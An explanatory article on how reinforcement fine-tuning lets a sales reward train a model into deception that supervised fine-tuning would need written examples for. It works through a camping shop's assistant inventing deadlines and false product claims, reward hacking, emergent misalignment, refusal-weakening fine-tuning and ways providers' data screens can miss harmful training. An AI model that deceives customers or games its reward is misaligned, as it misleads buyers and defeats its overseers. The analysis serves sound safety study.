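# Why reward-based customization enables misuse that example-based fine-tuning does not

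## What does a customer hand over in each kind of fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning is further training of an AI model that already works. Companies such as OpenAI and Amazon build large language models, programs that write text one piece at a time, and sell access to them. Many buyers want a more specialized assistant, such as one that follows their claims manual or knows their product range. For a fee, the provider uses material the customer supplies to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. The customer gets a private version of the model, which usually runs on the provider's computers.

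Providers sell fine-tuning in two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the customer uploads prompts with the desired answers, and training makes the model more likely to reproduce those answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), the customer uploads prompts and a method for scoring answers. The model writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

The straightforward way for a customer to get a deceptive model by SFT is to upload deceptive answers, which a provider worried about misuse could find by reading the upload. In RFT, a score such as "did the shopper buy?" contains nothing objectionable, but a model trained on it might learn to deceive because deception sometimes increases sales. RFT may therefore allow misuse that SFT does not. This argument has exceptions for both methods, which depend on exactly what the customer uploads.

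### Answers or a scoring rule

Microsoft (2026) shows the same question in both formats in its April notes on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. The SFT version contains an instruction to answer accurately, the question "What is the capital of France?", and the assistant's answer, "Paris". Training on that row makes the model more likely to answer "Paris" to that question. An answer that the customer supplies for the model to imitate is called a demonstration. The RFT version has the same instruction and question, but "Paris" is in a separate field, outside the conversation that the model reads. The model writes its own answer, and a program called the grader compares it with that field and returns a number, the reward.

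Microsoft's example makes the two methods look more similar than they are, because both files happen to contain the right answer. A grader doesn't need an answer key. It might run code that the model wrote to check whether it works, or have another model score the response. In *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends RFT for tasks such as those where the best response is hard to define in advance or where good examples cost too much to collect. Customers choose RFT partly so that they don't have to write the answers.

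### The training loop

OpenAI's guide to its own service, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, describes a cycle of sampling, grading and updating. The platform takes a prompt from the customer's file, the model writes several answers, and the grader scores each one. The platform then changes the weights slightly to make higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. It repeats this through the file, sometimes more than once, until the data run out or the customer settles on an intermediate version. Each answer the model writes for scoring is called a rollout. If the task is a conversation, the whole conversation is one rollout.

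In OpenAI's worked example, a fictional company called Copernicus wants a model to answer questions about its security policy. Each answer has a label (yes, no or needs review) and a short explanation. One grader gives 1 if the label matches a reference and 0 otherwise. A second grader, the language model GPT-4o, scores the explanation from 0 to 1 using a rubric the customer writes in its own words. The reward is the average of the two scores.

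Copernicus's policy does not mention whether the company encrypts data in transit, so the right label for that question is "needs review". A rollout with that label and an explanation that fits the policy earns 1. A second rollout has the right label, but its explanation is only a vague remark about encryption that scores 0.25 on the rubric, so it earns 0.625. A third answers yes and claims that the company encrypts everything, in transit and at rest. It scores 0 for the label and 0.5 for the explanation, so it earns 0.25. The update favours the first answer, even if its wording is nothing like what Copernicus had in mind.

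The uploads can be small. OpenAI suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples, and AWS suggests 100 to 200. The model writes far more text than this during training. For example, if it answers each of 500 prompts eight times and goes through the file three times, it produces 12,000 answers, and the customer need not read any of them.

RFT can only improve a model at tasks it already sometimes gets right. OpenAI warns that a model with a 0% success rate cannot improve this way, since it never produces a good answer to reinforce, and AWS advises customers in that position to run SFT first.

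### What can serve as a grader

The simplest grader in Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* is a string check, which returns 1 or 0 depending on whether the answer equals or contains a given text. A text-similarity grader gives partial credit based on how closely the answer resembles a reference. A code grader is a Python function that takes the answer and returns a number. It can run for up to two minutes and has no network access. For work that code cannot judge, a model grader sends the answer to another language model with the customer's instructions for scoring it. Customers can also combine several graders in a formula, as Copernicus does.

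All of these run inside the provider's systems, so the provider can read the code or marking instructions to see what a customer is rewarding. OpenAI also screens the training file automatically before training starts. Some graders, though, get the score from outside those systems. Microsoft has an endpoint grader in preview that sends each answer to a remote service and gets a number back, so the customer hands over little more than an address. On Bedrock, the AWS service for hosted models, a customer can write the reward as a Lambda function, a small program that AWS runs on demand. AWS advises customers to minimize calls to external services from the function, which implies that the function can make them.

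Outside scores are attractive because they can track what a business cares about, such as sales, approval ratings or completed tasks. The outcome that the reward measures is the customer objective. Real outcomes are awkward to train on because a purchase may come days after the conversation, and AWS wants reward functions to finish within seconds. The obvious substitute is a simulation in which a second language model plays the buyer and the reward depends on the simulated buyer's decision.

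### A shop that wants a sales assistant

Suppose an online camping gear shop customizes a sales assistant twice. The first time, it uses SFT and uploads 500 dialogues in which its staff answered shoppers honestly. The second time, it uses RFT and uploads 500 shopper questions without replies, along with a reward of 1 if a simulated customer buys by the end of the conversation and 0 otherwise. The simulated customer is another language model instructed to play someone with a budget and a trip in mind. A cruder version uses an ordinary model grader, which reads a single reply and judges whether a customer would buy.

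A reviewer at the provider sees 500 examples of how the assistant should talk in the upload for example-based fine-tuning, and questions about tents plus a rule about purchases in the upload for reward-based fine-tuning.

Suppose a simulated customer asks whether a certain tent keeps out heavy rain, and it does not. The model writes four rollouts. In the first, it admits this, and the customer leaves. In the second, it recommends a better tent, which is over budget. In the third, it promises that the tent will stay dry in any weather, and in the fourth it adds, with no basis, that only two are left at this price. The customer buys only in the last two, so those rollouts get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The update then makes both falsehoods a little more likely, although the shop asked for neither.

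Training could also favor honesty. If the honest reply had pointed to a cheap tarpaulin that solved the problem, it would have earned the reward of 1. Lying would earn much less reward if the simulated customer could check claims against the product page. The set-up gives an honest sale and a dishonest one the same reward, so which one training favors in practice is an empirical question.

### Intent, indifference and accident

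Some customers would misuse fine-tuning intentionally. A fraudster, for example, could reward an assistant whenever it gets a simulated pensioner to give up a card number. If the grader is a model, its instructions have to describe that outcome, and the provider could find the description. The provider may never receive the description if the grader is an outside endpoint.

Other customers would not care how the assistant meets its target. The camping shop, for example, might notice that the assistant invents shortages and keep it anyway because revenue is up. The shop's files would contain no harmful instruction, because the shop only wanted revenue.

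A well-meaning shop could also end up with the same assistant without noticing. Microsoft warns customers about a related problem, reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the job the customer intended. Signs include evaluation scores that rise while the visible quality of the output falls, and answers that satisfy the grader without the intended behaviour, such as a call to the wrong software tool in a form that still passes a pattern check. Microsoft advises customers to inspect outputs throughout training, test on varied real-world inputs and give part of the reward for other things, including safety. This would help a careful shop, but it fits the tent example imperfectly. There, the assistant did its job by selling the tent to the simulated customer, and the reward measured exactly what the shop meant it to measure. The problem was how the assistant made the sale, and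 someone would have to read the conversations and know the tents to notice it.

Some of these customers are much more to blame than others, and they call for different remedies, since a warning may help the careless shop but will do nothing about the fraudster. A provider can't always tell them apart by their files, because the indifferent shop and the well-meaning one can upload identical files, as can a fraudster who rewards sales without specifying how the model should make them.

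### Who offers RFT in December 2026

OpenAI introduced RFT in a research programme in December 2024. It later let verified organizations use the method on o4-mini, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1*. OpenAI is now phasing out fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026 it closed self-serve fine-tuning to organizations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027.

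RFT probably ended earlier. OpenAI's guide offers it only for o4-mini, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown on 23 October 2026. By mid-November, o4-mini was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, as expected if the shutdown went ahead.

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through Foundry, still offers RFT. Its May 2026 documentation lists RFT as generally available for o4-mini and in private preview for GPT-5, but Microsoft (2026) announced on 30 May that RFT for GPT-5 had moved to "gated" general availability, which means regular support commitments for customers whom Microsoft approves. Under the schedule Microsoft had published by June, the base version of o4-mini retires on 16 October 2026. After that, only existing customers can train it, until 16 April 2027 at the earliest. If the schedule held, a new customer in December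 2026 is left with GPT-5, which requires approval and whose base version is due to retire on 6 February 2027. At its 2026 Build conference, Microsoft also presented Frontier Tuning, which Data Science Dojo describes as customization by reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 are closed models, meaning the company keeps the weights and customers can use the models only through a service. AWS offers fine-tuning for both closed models and open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. Reinforcement fine-tuning on its Bedrock service began in December 2025 with Amazon's closed Nova 2 Lite, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average* (2025). By August 2026, Bedrock also supported two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B. SageMaker AI, a separate AWS product for developers, supports more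 models. It added a dozen open-weight models in March 2026, the largest of them gpt-oss-120b, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026).

Tinker, a service from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab that opened to everyone on 12 December 2025, trains only open-weight models. Developers write the fine-tuning procedure as a Python script, which Tinker runs across many processors (SiliconANGLE, 2025), so the customer's own code can do the scoring. In April 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Lineup* included models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama, Kimi and gpt-oss families. The company has since released its own open-weight model, Inkling, which, according to the developer Simon Willison, it intends as a base for customization on Tinker. LLM Reference, a directory of model providers, still listed Tinker as active in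 late November 2026.

RFT on closed models has therefore become scarce, while RFT on open-weight models is easy to buy. As a result, a provider's refusal restricts a customer more when the model is closed. If Microsoft turns a customer away, they have no obvious other place to train GPT-5, but a customer refused by AWS or Thinking Machines Lab can download an open-weight model and run the same loop on rented hardware, where no provider looks at the questions or the reward.

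## Does harmful supervised fine-tuning need harmful examples?

A provider that reads the camping shop's 500 honest dialogues has some reason to expect an honest assistant. But SFT makes the supplied answers more likely by changing weights that the model also uses for everything else it writes, so it can change behavior that the dialogues don't show. Researchers have found that training on harmless text can weaken a model's refusals, that training on bad code can lead a model to give malicious advice, and that a model trained on lists of numbers generated by another model can pick up that model's preference for cats.

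### What SFT minimizes

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the text so far. SFT adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity known as the loss, which is large when the model finds the customer's answers improbable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, give the standard form. For a file of *m* examples it amounts to

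$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(a_i \mid s_i, u_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the standing instruction in example *i*, $u_i$ is the user's message, $a_i$ is the supplied answer and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the loss has one term for every supplied token:

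$$-\log p_\theta(a_i \mid s_i, u_i) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_i, u_i, a_{i,<t})$$

Suppose a shopper in one of the shop's dialogues asks whether a tent keeps out heavy rain, and the staff member answers "No, the seams leak." Before training, the model might give "No" a probability of 0.2 as the first token and "Yes" 0.7. The loss term for that token is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. If an update raises the probability of "No" to 0.5, the term falls to about 0.7. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the combined probability of "Yes" and the other tokens falls by 0.3. The same happens at each later token of the answer.

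Every term in the SFT loss refers to a token in the training file. The model doesn't try out its own answers, and the loss is the same whether or not the shopper bought the tent. Training reinforces a lie that would have closed the sale only if a member of staff told it and the shop uploaded the conversation. This is the basis for the claim that harmful SFT needs harmful examples, which a provider can read.

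The examples also have to be good. Training pulls the model towards the supplied answers, so a model trained on clumsy scam messages will tend to write clumsy ones. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* gives a minimum of 10 examples and suggests starting with 50 "well-crafted demonstrations". Fifty conversations don't take much typing, but someone has to know how to do the task well. The guide also describes having a larger model write the examples for a smaller one, which helps only if the larger model can do the task and doesn't refuse. A customer could also use a score to choose which of a model's answers to train on, which makes SFT much more like RFT. The trained model can still do better than its examples, because it can combine what they show with what it already knows.

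In *TokenBuncher*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used SFT and RFT to train models to answer harmful questions. For SFT, they needed the questions and harmful answers to them. RFT took only the questions and a model to score the replies. The drop in performance on ordinary tasks was also 25.2% smaller with RFT. The paper proposes a defence against harmful RFT, which gives the researchers a reason to make RFT look dangerous. But the difference in what an attacker has to collect follows from the methods themselves. The experiment doesn't show that RFT can hide an attacker's purpose, because the questions were harmful and a provider could have found them in the upload.

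### Ten examples for under twenty cents

The best-known early case of harmful SFT did use harmful examples, but very few. Qi and colleagues took sets of 10, 50 and 100 harmful requests with harmful answers from a dataset that Anthropic had released for safety testing. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of the leading closed models, on each set for five passes. They then tested the resulting models with 330 harmful instructions they had written, covering 11 categories of use that OpenAI or Meta prohibited, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5.

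GPT-3.5 Turbo originally got the worst rating on 1.8% of the instructions. Training it on ten examples cost less than $0.20 and raised that rate to 88.8%. Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat went from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with fifty.

Ten examples can't teach a model to write malware, hate speech and bomb instructions, and the training data did not overlap with the test. In Stanford HAI's 2024 policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning*, the same researchers concluded that the training added no new undesirable behaviours. They thought it removed the guardrails and exposed behaviours the model already had. If they are right, the argument about the cost of good demonstrations applies only to skills that the model lacks or would use badly. For a skill the model has but normally refuses to use, a few examples of compliance may be enough,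 and their quality hardly matters.

OpenAI was already screening training files at the time. Its August 2023 launch announcement, *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, describes a check by the company's moderation tool and a system based on GPT-4. The check flagged none of the 100 harmful examples, but Qi and colleagues' own GPT-4 judge gave all 100 the highest harmfulness score. The file therefore contained harm that an automated system could detect, but OpenAI's screen was too lenient or too crude to catch it. Customers can also disguise harmful content so that screening misses it.

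Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before they published. OpenAI's launch announcement mentions only the screening of files, but its later guide adds a test of the finished model. OpenAI checks the model's behaviour in 13 categories, such as hate, violence and advice on illegal acts, and blocks deployment if too many answers in a category fail. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes similar checks for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Microsoft evaluates the training data before the job starts, then simulates conversations with the finished model before the customer can deploy it. Neither company's page mentions the study, so it may or may not have prompted OpenAI's added test. OpenAI scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and the study's result should not be taken as a measure of what ten examples would do to a current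 model.

### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Testing the finished model makes sense even if the file screen is perfect, because training on harmless examples can also make a model's replies more harmful. In the same study, Qi and colleagues also trained models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. One pass through Alpaca raised the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies with the worst rating from 5.5% to 31.8%. Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama-2-7b-Chat also got worse with both, but its share stayed below 20%.

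The loss helps explain this. In a file of ordinary requests, every demonstration is a helpful reply, so each update makes helpful replies more likely, and no term in the loss preserves refusals. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training, or that helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that benign training disrupts a mechanism that routes harmful requests to a refusal, and that the damage is recoverable.

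The effect also occurs in post-2023 models and with specialised data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two fairly small open-weight models, on school maths problems. Both became substantially less safe, though the drop was smaller than after training on harmful data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that a customer could use this effect on purpose, because a screen for explicitly harmful examples would find none.

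So fine-tuning can cause harm without harmful examples. But weakening a model's refusals is different from teaching it a harmful sales technique. If the camping shop's honest dialogues weakened its assistant's refusals, the assistant might be more willing to write a phishing email for someone who asks for one. (Fraud and deception were among the categories in which Qi and colleagues saw the most consistent weakening.) A shopper who asks about a tent isn't asking for anything harmful, so there is no refusal to weaken, and nothing in the training has favoured lying about the tent. If the shop added an instruction to invent shortages, the assistant with weakened refusals might comply where the original would have refused, but the shop would have thought of that strategy and written it down itself.

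### Flawed data that changes general conduct

Fine-tuning on bad examples from one narrow area can make a model behave badly in many others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming, an effect now known as emergent misalignment.

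Betley and colleagues also ran controls, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes. Training on secure code did not have the effect, and neither did training on insecure code when the framing made it educational. The educational data still contained the vulnerabilities, which suggests that the effect depends partly on what the answers imply about the assistant, namely that it is the sort that gives people unsafe code without telling them. The controls also separate this effect from the weakening of refusals that comes with harmless data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) makes the same point about later experiments, in which benign versions of the data did not produce comparable misalignment.

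Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions and three sets of answers, one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. They then gave the fine-tuned models 44 unrelated prompts and counted replies that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Only the wrong answers, both obvious and subtle, caused misalignment. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, one model fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

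The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones, and a provider's screen for hate and violence would be unlikely to stop a file of plausible but mistaken advice about brakes. The file can also contain correct answers. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, mild misalignment appeared with 25% incorrect answers for health and 75% for code. They caution that these figures are not lower bounds.

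Wang and colleagues explain this by how fine-tuning lowers the loss. During its original training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, some of them unpleasant. Strengthening a character who gives bad advice makes the bad advice in the fine-tuning file more probable, which lowers the loss, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They found one feature that responds strongly to the speech of morally dubious characters and named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned replies, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such replies.

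Later work mostly supports this account but complicates it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that bad data strengthened related features in four open-weight models, including features for deception and manipulation. Adjusting a single feature raised the rate of misaligned replies to as much as 62%. But *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026), which trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data, found that some of the resulting models behaved harmfully while still identifying themselves as aligned AI systems, so the idea of a persona that knows it is a villain doesn't describe those models very well.

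Emergent misalignment is a better counterexample than weakened refusals, because the model gives harmful advice that nobody asked for and that appears nowhere in the training file. The examples in the file are still flawed, though a provider might need a programmer or a doctor to see it. The kind of misconduct also depends somewhat on the data. Wang and colleagues report that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or violations of privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

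The training does not connect the misconduct to a result. If the camping shop uploaded subtly false claims about its tents, it might get an assistant that also lies about stoves, or it might just as easily get one that recommends a Ponzi scheme to a shopper who complains about prices. The loss would not distinguish a lie that makes a sale from one that drives the customer away. The change can also be easy to reverse. Training Wang and colleagues' insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned replies to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%.

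RFT can also cause emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues produced it in o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by using a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. A provider could have found the problem here too, in the grader's instructions.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported an effect, subliminal learning, in which even an expert could not find fault with the training examples, as they could in emergent misalignment. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters instruct one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers in the right format, then use SFT to train a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes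 says cats. Cloud and colleagues found this reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

A reviewer could read every line of that file and see only numbers. This is the clearest of the three counterexamples to the idea that harm taught by SFT is visible in the upload, at least if harmful traits are passed on in the same way as a love of cats.

Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. They trace it to LoRA, a common way to fine-tune with less compute that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The size of that addition depends on a setting called the rank. In their experiments with small open-weight models, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instruction. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its replies when it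 had the same instruction as in training and in 12.9% when it had none, compared with 8.9% before training. They did not find the effect in Llama 3.1.

This suggests that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to pass on a trait. But Nief and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning works, so the finding may not apply to commercial services. The dependence on a standing instruction is also only limited reassurance, because a deployed assistant may well run with the same one every day.

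Even where it works, subliminal learning copies a trait from a teacher model that already has it, such as a love of cats that someone told the teacher to have. To pass on a sales technique this way, a customer would first need a teacher that used it, and so would still have to write the technique down or find other training that produced it. Nief and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and bands, which are much simpler than a method of persuasion that has to respond to what a shopper says. Their results don't show that such a method would transfer.

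### What the customer still has to supply

SFT can make a model more harmful even when the training file has no harmful examples, so a clean file doesn't guarantee a safe model. But SFT gives the model no way to discover the particular harmful method a customer wants it to use to reach a particular goal. Someone has to demonstrate the method, describe it to a model whose refusals have weakened, or obtain a model that already uses it. File screening targets demonstrations and would miss the other two routes.

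This argument rests partly on the form of the loss and partly on missing evidence. These experiments measured compliance with harmful requests, malicious replies and favourite animals, but not sales. A model with stronger deception features might happen to sell more tents, but that would be luck, because SFT does not compare the model's lies with its honest answers and keep whichever sells more.

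## How can training find a behaviour that no example shows?

RFT makes that comparison at every update and makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether or not anyone thought of them beforehand. Reinforcement learning, the general method behind RFT, produced unplanned behaviour years before companies sold it as a service.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early case. OpenAI had trained an agent, a program that learns by acting and receiving rewards, to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect what most people take to be the aim, which is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other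 boats and went the wrong way round the course, but the agent still scored 20% more on average than human players.

Nobody had shown the agent how to go in circles in the lagoon. DeepMind (2020) attributes this behaviour to the points awarded for hitting targets, which made circling the best way to play, so a more skilful agent would have done it too. OpenAI suggested learning from demonstrations as one remedy. Nearly all human players try to finish the race, so an agent that imitated them would do the same.

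Before RFT begins, a language model has already learned habits from a vast amount of human writing. Which new behaviours training can find depends on how often the model already does something similar.

### What the training maximizes

A policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The reference model is the policy as it was before customization. In the usual formulation, training tries to raise the average reward without moving the policy too far from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

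$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

for a prompt $x$, averaged over all the prompts. Here $y$ is an answer, $r$ is its reward, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The first term is the average reward of the answers the policy writes. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved:

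$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero for an unchanged policy and grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model rarely gave. The number β sets how heavily training penalises this divergence, so a lower β lets the policy move further from the reference model to gain reward.

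Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, or divides it among several if they tie. A model trained that way loses fluency and variety, even with a perfect reward.

With the penalty, the best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

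Take each answer's old probability, multiply it by exp(reward/β), then divide everything by the total, $Z$, so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. To see why this is the best policy, combine the two terms of the objective and rearrange them, which gives

$$\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

The first part doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second part is never negative, and it is zero only when the policy equals $\pi^*$. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know the formula for $\pi^*$ as the Boltzmann distribution, and that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

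### The formula applied to the camping shop

Suppose the shop's assistant can make two kinds of pitch. An honest pitch sells to the simulated customer 50% of the time, and one with an invented deadline ("this price ends tonight") sells 90% of the time. Each sale earns a reward of 1, so the average rewards are 0.5 and 0.9. The reference model invents a deadline in 1% of its answers.

At β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the honest share of 0.99 by exp(5), which gives about 147, and the deadline share of 0.01 by exp(9), which gives about 81. The invented deadline therefore appears in 81/(147 + 81) of the answers, or about 36%. At β = 0.05, the exponents double and the deadline share rises to about 97%.

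| β | Answers with an invented deadline | Pitches that sell |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 50.6% |
| 0.2 | 7% | 52.8% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 64.2% |
| 0.05 | 97% | 88.7% |

The jump from 7% to 97% comes from the exponential. Only the gap between the two rewards matters, and it multiplies the odds of a false deadline by exp(0.4/β), which is about 7 at β = 0.2, 55 at β = 0.1 and 3,000 at β = 0.05. A modest change in β, a technical setting the shop might never think about, determines whether the assistant lies rarely or routinely.

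At β = 0.1, the policy stops at 36% because going further would increase the penalty more than the reward. Reaching 36% raises the average reward by 0.138 and incurs a penalty of 0.099. Reaching 97% would raise the average reward by 0.383 in total, but the total penalty would be 0.432.

The calculation doesn't depend on the deadline being false. Suppose the reference model also suggests a cheap tarpaulin in 1% of its answers, and this honest suggestion sells 95% of the time. At β = 0.05, the trained policy suggests the tarpaulin in 72% of its answers, which reduces the lying in this example. It still invents the deadline in 27%, because that pitch sells nearly as well and the penalty discourages the policy from using only the best pitch.

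SFT on the shop's 500 honest dialogues does not reinforce the invented deadline, because none of the supplied answers contains it. The deadline's probability would normally fall as the honest replies become more likely.

The formula describes the end point of ideal training, which real training may not reach. Some training doesn't use the penalty at all. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit KL penalty often gives similar results to stopping once the policy has moved a certain distance. A customer may therefore get much the same effect by training for longer as by lowering β.

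### One update, step by step

Training approaches the best policy by sampling answers, because nobody can list every possible answer and multiply its probability by the right factor. A widely used method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and the Chinese company DeepSeek later used to train its reasoning model R1. GRPO belongs to the same family as the "policy-gradient updates" in OpenAI's fine-tuning guide.

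For each prompt, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and the grader gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. GRPO then turns each reward into an advantage, which compares the answer with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The update makes every token in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the policy. *DeepSeekMath* shows that in both SFT and GRPO, each token's contribution to the update is a coefficient times the direction that makes the token more likely. SFT uses tokens from the customer's file and a coefficient that is always 1, while GRPO uses tokens the model generated and a coefficient that depends on the reward and can be negative.

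If the model invents a deadline in 1% of its answers, a group of eight answers to the shopper who asks whether the tent keeps out heavy rain has a 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%, chance of including at least one invented deadline. In the other 92.3% of groups, the update cannot reinforce the behaviour directly because no answer contains it. One pass through the shop's 500 questions would still produce about 39 groups with an invented deadline. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question, and a group of that size would include a behaviour that occurs in 1% of answers 47% of the time.

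If the reply with the invented deadline closes the sale and the seven honest replies, which admit that the tent leaks, all fail, the rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.33. The deadline reply's advantage is (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about +2.65, and each honest reply's is about −0.38. The model becomes more likely to invent a deadline in response to similar questions and less likely to give any of the seven honest replies.

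Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the general case for rewards of 0 and 1. If a fraction $p$ of the answers succeed, each success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, so the update pushes harder towards success when success is rarer. When seven of the eight answers succeed, each success gets only +0.38. This is sensible for maths problems, where a rare correct answer is worth learning from. In the shop, however, a lie that makes a sale gets its largest push with shoppers who hardly ever buy from an honest assistant.

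Most groups are less one-sided, because honest pitches sell half the time overall. If the deadline answer and three of the seven honest ones sell, those four get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1. The update rewards honest and dishonest sales equally. Over many groups, the deadline answer gains because it fails less often than the honest ones. With the shop's figures, a deadline answer gets an average advantage of about +0.74, and the honest answers in the same groups average about −0.11.

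The same averaging separates the deadline from the rest of the reply. The grader scores the whole answer, so in a winning reply training reinforces "Hello" as strongly as "this price ends tonight". But "Hello" also appears in replies that fail, so over many groups the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel. Phrases that appear more often in sales than in failures keep becoming more likely, without anyone having to identify which phrase led to the sale.

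Dividing by the standard deviation also strengthens the reward relative to the penalty. When half the pitches sell, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles the gap between the two pitches. At the start of training, a β of 0.1 in GRPO therefore acts more like the 0.05 in the table.

### Behaviour that the model almost never tries

If the reference model never gives an answer, that answer's probability stays at zero, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. Mroueh's proof that GRPO increases the success rate likewise assumes that the rate starts above zero. OpenAI describes the same limit when it warns that a model with no successes cannot improve through RFT.

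Language models rarely give a reply a probability of exactly zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a model usually gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, but that the probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small. Any particular 200-word reply is very improbable, even an honest one, so the relevant figure is the combined probability of all the replies that use the same tactic.

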